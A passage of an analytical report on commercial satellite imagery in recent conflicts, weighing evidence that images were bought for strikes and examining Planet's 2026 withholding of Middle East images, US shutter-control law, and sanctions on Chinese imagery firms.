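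Even so, 70 per cent is far higher than the recall of general open-vocabulary detectors on overhead images, the best of which found about a quarter of the objects in the test described earlier. Drones fly much closer to their subjects, and Ukraine has an unusually good supply of training data. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes a library of labelled drone images of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and other drones. This suits a closed-set detector, since the army knows in advance which objects it wants to find.

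Analysis is scarce in Ukraine, where a system trained on this library examines more than 100,000 video streams a month, more than people could watch attentively. Troops see its results in Delta, software that combines battlefield data from many sources. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, describe screens that frame Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to tell apart in orange, for a person to judge.

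Both sides also try to fool the people and software looking for them. According to Scientific American, they have deployed inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers onto runways. A painted bomber could easily fool a detector that uses optical images, but it should look quite different from a real one in a radar image because it has no height or metal edges.

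### Orders for images before Russian strikes

In 2024 The Atlantic reported a suspicion that Russia was buying pictures of its targets from American companies. An anonymous executive at a firm that analyses satellite images had noticed a pattern in the companies' archives of Russian missiles hitting places in Ukraine days or weeks after somebody ordered pictures of them. For example, customers requested images of a remote airfield near Myrhorod at least nine times in the week before missiles struck it on 2 April 2022. ITC.ua notes in its summary that satellites sometimes photographed a place again after the strike, perhaps to check the damage.

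The Ukrainian open-source intelligence agency Molfar (2024) examined 321 Russian strikes between 24 February and 31 December 2022. It concluded that somebody had ordered images of the exact location a few days before 277 of them (86 per cent). Molfar treats this as confirmation that Russia used the images.

The percentage means little without a comparison. If customers ordered pictures of a site twice a week on average, at random times, the chance of at least one order in any given week would be 1 − e⁻², which is also 86 per cent. The orders would be suspicious if similar sites that Russia did not attack attracted far fewer, but Molfar describes no such comparison. The archives contain tens of thousands of images of Ukraine, so matches are easy to find.

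Molfar's selection method makes chance matches even more likely. It chose images by the date a satellite took them, but described them as orders. Planet, one of the companies whose images it searched, photographs the world's land every day whether or not anyone has placed an order.

Many other customers wanted satellite images of Ukraine in 2022. Allied governments needed to know the condition of its airfields, and news organisations wanted images of damage. Russia hit some places repeatedly, including the town of Starokostiantyniv, so an image ordered to check the damage from one strike could count as a warning of the next.

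Molfar's most interesting example is a village of about 600 people in the Sumy region, with a railway station nearby. Someone bought a Maxar image of the area two days before Russia shelled it in October 2022. Few people would normally order an image of such a place, so chance is a less convincing explanation. But even a minimum order usually covers 25 square kilometres, so the buyer may have been interested in something else in the image.

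Maxar said it had stopped doing business with Russian entities in March 2022 and had tightened its controls on images of Ukraine. Planet reviewed the orders placed before strikes and found no evidence of misuse. However, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia’s precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery* reports that neither company disclosed whether it suspected Russia of using its satellites, or what it did to detect Russian front companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles* (2024) reports that the centre asked eight companies about Molfar's findings and received no replies.

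Molfar's staff also approached resellers without revealing who they were, and one agreed to sell them Maxar images. This suggests that a reseller's checks could fail, but not that Russia bought the images in Molfar's sample. Jack O'Connor, who teaches satellite image analysis at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed some of the cases for The Atlantic. He thought the data supported Ukraine's suspicion but did not prove a causal link.

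Researchers would need the customers' names to test the suspicion properly, and only the companies and their resellers hold those. Many of the targets in Molfar's examples, such as an aircraft repair plant and an oil depot, were also fixed and well known, so Russia would have needed new images only to time a strike or check the damage.

### Chinese images and the Wagner Group

On 26 January 2023 the US government imposed sanctions on six people and 12 organisations, including the Chinese satellite company Spacety. The US Treasury announced them in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Proxy Wagner Group as a Transnational Criminal Organization*. According to Bloomberg's *US Targets Chinese Company in Broader Russia Sanctions Push*, the Treasury accused Spacety and its Luxembourg subsidiary of providing "satellite imagery orders over locations in Ukraine" to a Russian technology company. The Treasury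 said the purpose was "to enable Wagner combat operations", referring to the Wagner Group, a Russian private army then fighting in Ukraine.

The Treasury described a supply of radar images and the reason for it, but did not link any image to an attack. It also described a sale to an intermediary, so Spacety might not have known who would end up using the images. Spacety denied helping Russia's invasion or working with Wagner, and said it had had no ties with Russia since international sanctions began, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese satellite start-up named in US sanctions aimed at Wagner group*. Bloomberg found no indication that the Chinese government knew about Spacety's role.

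Later evidence shows that a Russian company did obtain images from a satellite that Spacety built. Hendrickx (2026), in *Flying under the radar*, examined a radar satellite that L5, a Russian start-up, markets as Elsat-1. A presentation by Russia's emergencies ministry labelled it TY39, and TY is the prefix that Spacety's factory uses. Another Russian company had published orbital data under the name TY39, and the data matched Chaohu-1, a satellite launched in February 2022. L5 offers images at 1 m resolution and delivers them within three to four hours.

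Hendrickx's identification is persuasive because it rests on two independent clues, a factory label and an orbit. It suggests that sanctions on Spacety failed to keep its satellites' images out of the Russian market, but it does not confirm the earlier charge about Wagner. L5 said in December 2025, nearly three years after the sanctions, that it had acquired the rights to a Chinese satellite, and the pictures in the ministry's presentation showed flooding, pollution and wreckage at sea.

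### The Houthis and ships in the Red Sea

Yemen's Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea and Gulf of Aden in November 2023. On 17 April 2025 the US State Department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said that Chang Guang, the Chinese operator that the department later also accused of helping Iran, "is directly supporting Iran-backed Houthi terrorist attacks on US interests". She gave no details at first, but then referred to "a Chinese company providing satellite imagery to the Houthis", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US says Chinese satellite firm aiding attacks by Yemen’s Houthis* (2025).

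Bruce's statement confirmed part of a Financial Times report from earlier that day. US officials had told the newspaper that the Houthis were using the images to target American warships and international shipping, according to The Algemeiner's *US Says Chinese Satellite Firm Supporting Houthi Attacks on American Interests* (2025). The claim is plausible, but Bruce did not identify a ship that the Houthis had hit with the help of an image. She said the United States had raised the matter privately with Beijing, which suggests that Washington considered its evidence strong enough to act on before making it public.

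Images would have been most useful against warships, which do not have to broadcast their positions through AIS as most large merchant ships do. Because warships keep moving, the Houthis would have needed frequent images or another source of location data. The Maritime Executive suggests several sources, including satellites whose images Iran and Russia probably shared, and Iranian spy ships, though these had left the area some months earlier.

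The same article estimates that Chang Guang's constellation, which had 100 satellites in 2024, could photograph any point in the area every ten minutes. At Vantor's best rate of 15 visits a day from ten satellites, 100 satellites would make 150 visits a day, or one about every ten minutes. A ship travelling at 30 km/h covers only 5 km in that time. But the estimate assumes evenly spaced visits and ignores night and cloud. At BlackSky's price of $1,100 a scene, 150 images a day would cost $165,000, although Chang Guang may have charged less or nothing.

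### The Pahalgam orders

On 22 April 2025, five gunmen attacked tourists in a valley near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and shot 26 civilians dead at close range, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a US research centre. Just over two weeks later, ThePrint's *Orders for Pahalgam satellite images from US firm peaked* reported that customers had placed at least 12 orders for Maxar images of the area between 2 and 22 February, twice the usual number. They placed none in March, one on 12 April, and two after the attack.

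ThePrint, an Indian news site, saw the order dates on Maxar's customer portal. The portal did not show the buyer, the buyer's country or the image resolution. Orders for the area began in June 2024, some months after a Pakistani company, Business Systems International (BSI), became a Maxar partner. An American court had sentenced BSI's founder in 2022 for illegally exporting computer equipment to Pakistan's atomic energy agency. ThePrint acknowledged that nothing in the data connected BSI to the orders.

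Maxar replied that BSI had not ordered new images of Pahalgam or the surrounding areas that year, or bought any from the archive. ThePrint's *Controversial Pakistani firm BSI removed as partner from US satellite company’s website* reports that Maxar removed BSI from its list of partners hours later and did not answer questions about whether it had checked BSI's background. Firstpost's *Why Maxar Technologies, US firm, is under scanner* (2025) reports that Maxar rejected the coverage as false and misleading. Partnering with a company with that history may show poor vetting, but it is not evidence of who ordered the images.

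A rise in orders of this size is also not very unusual. If customers normally place six orders in three weeks, at random times, chance produces 12 or more in about 2 per cent of three-week periods. There were about 16 three-week periods between June 2024 and April 2025, so the chance of seeing at least one such peak was more than a quarter. Peaks are even more common in practice because orders tend to cluster, as a customer who wants to follow a place buys several pictures. The region also interests India's armed forces, which are among Maxar's customers.

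Even if a purchase were proven, it would still be unclear how the images helped the attackers. Gunmen on foot did not need coordinates for a weapon, and an image from February could not have shown who would be in the valley in April. It might have helped them plan routes, but older images would also have shown the paths and forests. A standing person covers about two pixels in any satellite image on general sale, which is too few for the "facial profiles" of people on the street that one expert told ThePrint some satellite images allow.

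### Checking official claims and documenting attacks

*The violence leaves a mark* (Pultarova, 2026) argues that governments find it harder to hide crimes because journalists and human-rights groups use the same commercial images to investigate attacks. In April 2022, photographs from Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops had just left, showed bodies lying in the streets. Russia claimed the scenes were staged, but satellite images disproved this, according to *Space brings transparency to the war in Ukraine* (Axios, 2023).

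The method relies on the satellite operator's record of when it took each picture. If a body is visible on a day when Russian troops still held the town, nobody can have put it there after they left. Analysts also need photographs or video from the ground to establish what the dark shape is, because a body lying on a road covers only about 6 by 2 pixels at a resolution of 30 cm.

Airwars, a London organisation that investigates harm to civilians, used Planet's images to study the attack that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah in southern Lebanon in 2023. Its director told the Columbia Journalism Review that the images helped identify the Israeli military vehicles that were probably responsible. Airwars also used Planet's images to document harm from US military action in Yemen in 2025.

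Investigators can tolerate delays that would make a picture useless for directing a weapon. A picture of a vehicle at the time of an attack is just as useful to them a month later, when the vehicle has gone. Ceasefire observers need newer pictures, but a day's delay matters less to them than to someone trying to hit a lorry. Archive images are therefore especially valuable for this work, and they are also the cheapest. In Bucha and southern Lebanon, investigators already knew the place and date, so they needed the right picture and somebody able to interpret it. A detector would help more with finding burned villages across a province when nobody has reported which ones to examine.

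### Whether images or analysis were scarce

The last column of the table gives the input that seems to have limited each user most.

| Case | Images and supplier | Known software | Link to an attack | Scarcer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's strikes using satellite images | Optical from Vantor, radar from ICEYE | A system that delivers images to soldiers' devices | Strong: reporters describe particular strikes | Images |
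| Ukraine's drone video | Its own drones and cameras | Avengers, trained on labelled footage | Strong: troops use the detections in combat | Analysis |
| Russia's strikes in 2022 | Unknown buyers, from Maxar, Planet and others | None known | Weak: timing only | Images, if Russia bought them |
| Wagner Group | Radar from Spacety through a Russian company | None known | Officially alleged, with no particular attack | Images |
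| Houthis | Images from Chang Guang | None known | Officially alleged, with no particular attack | Images |
| Pahalgam | Unknown buyers, from Maxar | None known | Very weak: timing only | Unknown |
| Investigations in Bucha and Lebanon | Commercial images, including Planet's | None known | Not applicable | Images |

Images were scarcer than analysis in five of the seven cases, if the suspicion in the Russian case is correct. Analysis was scarcer in one case, which did not involve satellites. On this evidence, better detectors would so far have made less difference than a new supplier, a faster connection or permission to share images.

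The sample probably understates the importance of software. A government can discover and sanction a company that sold images, and a journalist can find an order in an archive, but neither can easily tell when someone is running a detector on their own computer.

The balance may also be changing in Ukraine, as Vantor's satellites can now photograph up to 7 million square kilometres a day. An army that received daily images of 100,000 square kilometres at a resolution of 30 cm would save more with a better detector than with another satellite. The images would fill about 1.1 million tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. At 10 seconds a tile, looking through them would take nearly 3,100 hours, or an eight-hour day for almost 400 people. If a detector flagged 1 per cent of the tiles for people to check at two minutes each, the work would take about 370 hours, and reducing that share to 0.1 per cent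 would cut it to 37.

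## How imagery companies and governments restrict satellite pictures

In most of the conflicts described above, images were scarcer than analysis, so withholding images is the most direct way to stop an opponent from using commercial satellites. The broadest restriction so far began on 4 April 2026, when Planet Labs, at the US government's request, stopped routinely releasing new pictures of Iran and much of the Middle East.

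### Ways to hold back a picture

A company that sells satellite pictures of a port may want to stop hostile buyers from using them to locate mobile cranes. It can start by checking its customers and refusing anyone who is under sanctions or will not identify themselves. This stops open purchases, but a reseller may be less careful, as Molfar's undercover enquiries suggested, and an approved customer may publish the pictures.

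The company can also refuse particular orders, such as a request for a new picture of the port. Customers can still buy older pictures and the daily ones that Planet takes without waiting for orders.

An imagery company can release every picture to customers after a delay. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that Planet held back its images for 30 days during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. A delay hides where a port's cranes are today, but not its quays and fuel tanks, or the corner where drivers leave the cranes every night.

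Lowering the resolution hides small objects permanently. A car covers about 90 pixels at 30 cm per pixel but two at 2 m per pixel, so a buyer could still count the ships in a port but not the lorries on its quay.

Blocking the area completely also stops a buyer from studying fixed buildings, unless older pictures are already in circulation. But a small gap in otherwise complete coverage shows that something there is sensitive. Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, summarises a New York Times investigation that found gaps over Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. Blocking a whole region reveals less about which sites are sensitive, but it also removes pictures of farms, towns and hospitals.

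Finally, the company can block an area and release pictures case by case. An aid group can then ask for an image of a bridge its lorries need to cross. But customers can request pictures only of events they already know about, so they are unlikely to discover new ones this way. The company also decides whose reasons are good enough.

### Planet's restrictions in 2026

Planet usually releases its high-resolution images within a few hours. On 6 March, six days after the Iran war began, it announced a 96-hour delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and neighbouring conflict zones, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising an article in The Economist, reports that a researcher found the same day that images of Iran's coast had disappeared, though they had been available the day before.

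Planet told customers on 9 March that it was extending its image delay to 14 days, according to Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). It also added all of Iran and nearby allied bases to the restricted area. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said no government body had requested the change, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*.

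The next step did follow a government request. In a 4 April email to customers, quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Planet wrote that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" over the region. Planet withheld images taken from 9 March onward and expected to continue until the conflict ended. It would still release pictures case by case for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest", according to The Wire (2026).

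The backdating is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Under the 14-day delay, customers should already have had access to images taken up to 21 March, so the hold withdrew about 12 days of pictures that a hostile buyer could have copied.

Planet declined to say how far the restrictions extended. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, checked its own account on Planet's portal and found that the restrictions seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza (Murphy, *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*). Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, adds that Planet withheld its daily images at 3 to 5 m resolution as well as its sharper ones. The security reason for withholding the coarser images is weaker, because they can show ships and large aircraft but not individual lorries.

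### Whether the hold ended

Planet had tied the hold to the end of the conflict, and it did not lift the hold immediately after a ceasefire. More than a month into a temporary ceasefire, BBC Verify's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* reported that the damage had been hard to judge because the United States had sought to limit satellite coverage.

By early July, Planet had restored access to images taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). Customers had waited almost four months for the oldest of them. The approximately 250,000 high-resolution images showed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) also reported the restoration.

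Some limits remained or returned. In late August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) described continuing problems with coverage of Iran and Gaza. Yet Reuters distributed a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, which appears in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). That picture could have come from either normal access or a case-by-case release.

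Ollie Ballinger, an open-source analyst, and Zach Toombs, a journalist, gave the clearest recent account of the restrictions in The New York Times in November. By then Planet had only partly restored access to images of the Middle East, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that companies were still limiting access, but it also cited The New York Times and may have been repeating the same article. It is unclear whether Planet tightened its limits again after Iran's July attack on the base in Jordan or had never fully lifted them.

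### Vantor's controls

Vantor mainly restricts who can buy its images. During a conflict, it may limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where US and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are attacking. An approved customer, such as an allied army, may therefore get current images of a place when a newspaper cannot buy month-old ones. A spokesperson said Vantor was applying these controls to parts of the Middle East (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Arana reports that the company has also long refused to distribute images of US and allied bases.

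Vantor says that it sets these controls itself and that the US government did not contact it. This appears to conflict with Planet's statement that the government had asked all providers to withhold images. Both companies could be right if officials thought Vantor's existing controls were strict enough, but the Pentagon has not said whom it asked.

CJR reports that early in the war, Vantor released some high-resolution images to the media, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, and within days stopped releasing pictures from the Gulf. People who relied on those releases would have seen much more of what US and Israeli forces had hit than of what Iran had hit.

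### US law on satellite images

A company that operates an imaging satellite from the United States needs a licence from the Department of Commerce. Congress created the present licensing system in 1992, and its rules are in Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They let the government stop or delay the taking or sale of commercial satellite images, a power called shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

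The department rewrote the rules in 2020 so that the power depends on what foreign companies sell. If a US satellite's images are substantially the same as ones available from companies outside the US licensing system, the government cannot use shutter control on it. If only US companies can supply such images, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a "limited-operations directive" at the request of the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State. The directive can temporarily stop a company from taking pictures of an area, selling them, or both. As foreign satellites improve, more US satellites should become exempt from shutter control.

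The government also promised in 2020 to limit any restriction to the "smallest area" and the "shortest period necessary", but a request does not have to meet this test. Planet's hold covered most of a region and had no fixed end date, and no official had to explain publicly why a smaller area or a shorter period would not have been enough. A request can also cover satellites that are exempt from an order.

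A company can in theory refuse a government request, though not an order. Refusing may be expensive, because US defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 per cent of some operators' revenue, according to Рудич. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite project Common Space, told BBC Verify that when the largest customer is also the regulator, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin".

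A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order, because there is no order to overturn. Even an order would be difficult for a newspaper to fight as censorship, because the government would be giving it to a satellite operator and not to a publisher. If the government made a request, a newspaper could argue that officials had coerced the company, citing *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech the government dislikes. But the newspaper would probably have to show that there was a threat behind the request.

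Government contracts may soon restrict satellite imagery more than the law does. In 2026, the House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, Militarnyi reports. If the plan required limits on sales in government contracts, those companies would have to follow them even without a shutter-control order.

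The US government has used its buying power to block access to satellite pictures before. On 7 October 2001, the day US air strikes began in Afghanistan, its mapping agency signed a contract for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with 1 m resolution. According to Kruczek, the agency paid more than $1.9 million for the initial coverage, and the deal lasted about five months. It worked because only one company sold pictures that detailed. Today, one new 50 cm picture of all of Iran would cost about $20 million at SkyFi's list price, and the government would also have to outbid the customers of every other operator.

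### Rules on Israel, and German and Canadian law

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment is the only US legal restriction on satellite images that names a particular country. Since 1997, it has barred US companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. Officials kept the limit at 2 m per pixel until 2020, when they lowered it to 0.4 m after recognising that twelve companies in eight countries already sold images sharper than the old limit. The change raised the number of pixels covering a car from 2 to about 50.

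The amendment was meant to keep pace with the market, but it did not. Kruczek notes that Airbus and a South Korean supplier were selling images of Israel sharper than 2 m by 2012. US companies could not sell images that sharp for about another eight years.

Germany regulates individual sales. Under its Satellite Data Security Act of 2007, a company that sells detailed images must check whether each request is sensitive, based on how much the image shows, what area it covers, how recent it is, who wants it and where the data will go. If the request is sensitive, the company needs permission from the federal export control office. A seller could therefore refuse an unknown buyer a new picture of a battlefield but sell a journalist a year-old picture of the same place. This is more precise than blocking a whole region, but it depends on the seller knowing who the real buyer is.

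Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act of 2005 is closer to US shutter control. Ministers can order a licensed operator to interrupt or restrict its service if continuing would harm Canada's defence or international relations. They can also require the operator to serve the government first, which during a crisis can give the government more images and leave fewer for other customers.

### The suspension of Ukraine's access in 2025

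In March 2025, the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a programme through which it shares commercial satellite images it has bought. President Trump had just paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The United States ended the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The timing suggests that the United States was using the images, along with its other support, to put pressure on Ukraine.

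The government could close the Ukrainian accounts without using shutter control because it was paying for the service. Ukraine still had its crowdfunded ICEYE radar images.

The episode made other governments wary of depending on Washington. Companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from countries that wanted their own satellites and data, CJR reports. Ukraine had itself sought restrictions in May 2024, when it announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of pictures of its territory because it feared that Russia would use them.

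### What a delay prevents

The value of a delay depends on how long objects stay in one place. If an object is equally likely to leave on any day, the chance that it is still there after time *t* is

chance = e^(−*t* / *m*)

where *m* is its average stay. The table uses invented but plausible stays for civilian objects. Four hours represents Planet's normal service.

| Object | Average stay | Still there after 4 hours | After 96 hours | After 14 days |
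|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry at a berth | 6 hours | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Mobile crane | 3 days | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| Field hospital | 60 days | 100% | 94% | 79% |
| Fuel depot | 30 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Planet's first delay would have made pictures of ferries useless for finding them again, and the second would have done the same for cranes. Neither delay would have protected the fuel depot. An indefinite hold adds the most protection for objects such as the field hospital. By the time Planet restored the oldest withheld images, after about 118 days, the hospital would have had only a 14 per cent chance of still being there.

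Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center in California, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold did. The table supports his claim for moving objects, but an old picture can still help an attacker by revealing habits, such as the unprotected spot where a US radar aircraft had repeatedly parked before Iran destroyed the plane. It can also show whether an earlier strike worked and which buildings to hit again.

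The second use matters more in a long war. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute, told The Economist that nobody had been prepared for a long conflict and that the usual delay of 24 or 48 hours was not designed for one. A picture that arrives two weeks after a single exchange of missiles may be useless to the attacker, but it can still help with the next attack if the war continues for months.

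### Foreign satellites and free images

US restrictions do not bind foreign operators. According to Militarnyi, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after US companies stopped supplying images, Chinese and other providers quickly offered pictures of the same places. Some journalists bought images through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and others turned to Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image. Airbus told CJR only that it complied with sanctions and export rules.

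Iran had other sources of images, and its news agencies published pictures of damaged US bases despite the hold. The hold may still have reduced the number of images Iran received or delayed them.

Removing one supplier can still slow an opponent down. Suppose three companies each sell one satellite picture of a port a day, taken eight hours apart. If one company stops selling, the average gap between pictures rises from 8 to 12 hours, and the longest to 16. The longer gaps make a ferry harder to follow but make almost no difference to someone studying a fuel depot. The effect would also be smaller for a buyer with access to a large constellation such as Jilin-1.

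Rival companies and the US Geological Survey kept publishing pictures during Planet's two-week delay, according to The Pioneer's *Satellite images reveal Iran war damage*. The European Union's free Sentinel images also remained available, but they are too coarse for many questions. Christoph Koettl, a journalist at The New York Times, told BBC Verify that he could not tell cars apart in them. They were detailed enough for large subjects, and Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island. Bloomberg and others used them to show tankers that were probably loading there.

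Public images can face restrictions too. In November 2026, the European Union confirmed limits on its own satellite images, and an investigation documented a 24-hour delay on images of Gaza and the West Bank, according to Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026). That is short compared with Planet's hold, but it shows that users cannot always count on getting free images immediately.

### What journalists and aid groups lost

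Before the restrictions, commercial satellite images let reporters publish information about the war sooner than governments did. On 2 March, CNN showed a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six Americans, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. Early investigations of the strike on the school in Minab also relied heavily on satellite pictures, and they linked the strike to US forces while President Trump was denying US involvement.

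The school was hit on 28 February, before Planet imposed any delay. If the 96-hour rule had already applied, reporters would have waited until 4 March for Planet's first pictures of the damage. The 14-day rule would have delayed the pictures until 14 March, and the indefinite hold perhaps until July. Reporters could have used videos and other companies' images in the meantime, but with less certainty. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said that without recent images, its findings "require more careful qualification", according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

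Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told the Columbia Journalism Review that satellite images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. A military wants to hide almost exactly the same period, so a delay long enough to protect a ship or vehicle also slows reporters, even if nobody intends it to.

Planet's daily coverage was also hard to replace as a way to discover events. Logan Williams of Bellingcat said it helped his team find new subjects to investigate and follow ships carrying stolen grain. A single purchased image is a poor substitute because the buyer has to already know where to look.

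Aid groups lost information they had used to plan their work. Oxfam used satellite images in Gaza to check whether water systems it could not visit were still working and to decide what equipment to bring. The hold may also have made false pictures harder to expose. Amir Farhand, founder of the Australian mapping platform Soar.Atlas, told BBC Verify that his platform had recorded "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery" during the war. He did not measure how much of the increase the restrictions caused.

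### The security case and the transparency case

Todd Harrison, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and former US Air Force captain, makes the security case for restricting images. He told BBC Verify that Iran had little satellite surveillance of its own and depended on Russia, China and whatever it could buy, so images from US and European companies would be "enormously valuable" for choosing targets and checking the results of strikes. Ukrainian troops have used Vantor's images to find and strike Russian positions, which supports his argument. Iran might have been able to use similar images against US forces.

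The evidence that Iran did so is much weaker. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US company, though Iran could have bought them through an intermediary. Without such evidence, supporters of the hold have to rely on what Iran could have done, and they have not shown that withholding the images prevented an attack.

Critics suspect another motive for the indefinite hold. Lair guessed that it was probably embarrassment over what open sources had revealed, and Greer thought the government mainly wanted to restrict the public's view of the war. According to 林, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a US group that studies space policy, argued that such measures sometimes seem to limit public understanding of a war more than they change the military balance.

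The order of events fits both explanations. The restrictions tightened after reporters revealed damage to US bases and linked US forces to the school strike, but also as the war went on and Iran kept attacking. The size of the restricted area does not settle the question either. Ballinger and Toombs object that it included Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as places where US troops were stationed. But Planet said it also aimed to protect allied forces, and Israeli troops operated in both Gaza and southern Lebanon.

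When reporters asked about the school, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". US investigators later reached the same main conclusion as the journalists, which is a strong argument for keeping some independent access to satellite images.

Harrison expects governments to request more such restrictions, even as new foreign suppliers make them less effective. A fixed two-week delay, limited to places where forces are operating, would keep most of the protection for moving forces and let reporters check official accounts within the month. It would not stop an opponent from studying fixed bases or checking the results of old strikes, but an indefinite US hold cannot reliably stop that either while other countries sell the same pictures.

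## Other responses: sanctions, software controls, privacy law and concealment

The US government could ask Planet Labs to hold back its pictures, but it had no such influence over Chinese companies, so it sanctioned three of them on 8 May 2026. Governments can also restrict the software that searches images, limit the sale of phone data, hold suppliers responsible for attacks and hide their own forces better. The value of each response depends on which step from picture to strike it disrupts, who can enforce it, how it can fail and how much it hinders people who use the same data for ordinary work.

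### The sanctions of May 2026

Sanctions target the first steps by penalizing companies that supply images or analysis. The State Department based these sanctions on the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13949* (2020), which targets Iran's trade in conventional arms. The order freezes any property of a listed company that is in the United States or held by Americans. It also bars Americans from sending the company money, goods or services, or receiving any from it.

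The Treasury can then list anyone who gives a listed company material help. This could matter for MizarVision, which has no satellites of its own. A reseller in Europe or Asia that sold it images would risk losing access to American banks and customers.

The US State Department sanctioned MizarVision and The Earth Eye under a clause for those who "provide to Iran" services or assistance related to the use of arms. It sanctioned Chang Guang under a different clause, which also covers activity that merely "poses a risk" of contributing to the spread of arms or items for military use. The clause about risk seems to fit MizarVision better, because the department accused MizarVision only of publishing "open-source images" but accused Chang Guang of taking pictures at Iran's request.

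By using the other clause, the department implied that publishing a picture openly can count as assisting a particular reader. Malagis' *US Sanctions Target Iran's Military Procurement and Geospatial Intelligence Supply Chain*, a post on a mapping industry blog, concludes that working from open sources no longer protects a company. The same reasoning could in principle apply to a foreign newspaper that printed a labelled picture of a damaged base.

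### Penalties for publishing

The United States had acted against foreign publishers before. In 2021 it seized the websites of several news outlets it accused of spreading Iranian propaganda, and some turned out to belong to Iranian dissidents, according to Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026).

US courts have become more willing to question such sanctions. Five days after the State Department listed MizarVision, Judge Richard Leon blocked sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN investigator who had urged the International Criminal Court to prosecute company executives. He found that the government was probably punishing her for speech alone. Earlier, in July 2025, a New York court ruled for other plaintiffs against the order on the International Criminal Court because it restricted the content of speech, according to Mondaq's *The International Criminal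 Court, US Sanctions and the First Amendment*.

These rulings would probably not help MizarVision. Leon relied on Albanese's connections to the United States, which include property and an American daughter. MizarVision has no known connections of this kind, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A higher court could also overturn Leon's ruling. The government would argue that labelling military aircraft in a war is closer to assistance than to opinion.

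Congress has also limited the use of sanctions against published material. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which the order partly rests, exempts trade in "informational materials", including photographs. Regulators have read the exemption narrowly, but Pryor Cashman's *Get Your Popcorn Ready* argues that their reading may be harder to defend now that the Supreme Court no longer requires judges to defer to such interpretations. The Treasury's rules apply the exemption only to works that already exist. Under those rules, an American might lawfully buy an existing picture of a harbour from a sanctioned company but not commission a new one.

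Sanctions on a speaker also deter people who only want to listen. The Middle East Studies Association, a US academic group, invited Albanese to speak online in January 2026, then worried that its members might face severe penalties. Its lawyers asked the Treasury for an assurance, and the dispute took two months to resolve, according to the Knight Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders*. A researcher who wants to check MizarVision's labels now has similar reasons for caution. Moshirnia (2013) warned in *Valuing Speech and OSINT in the Face of Judicial Deference* that discouraging foreign speech would harm open-source intelligence and the crisis maps that relief workers build from it.

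### Why the sanctions may have little effect

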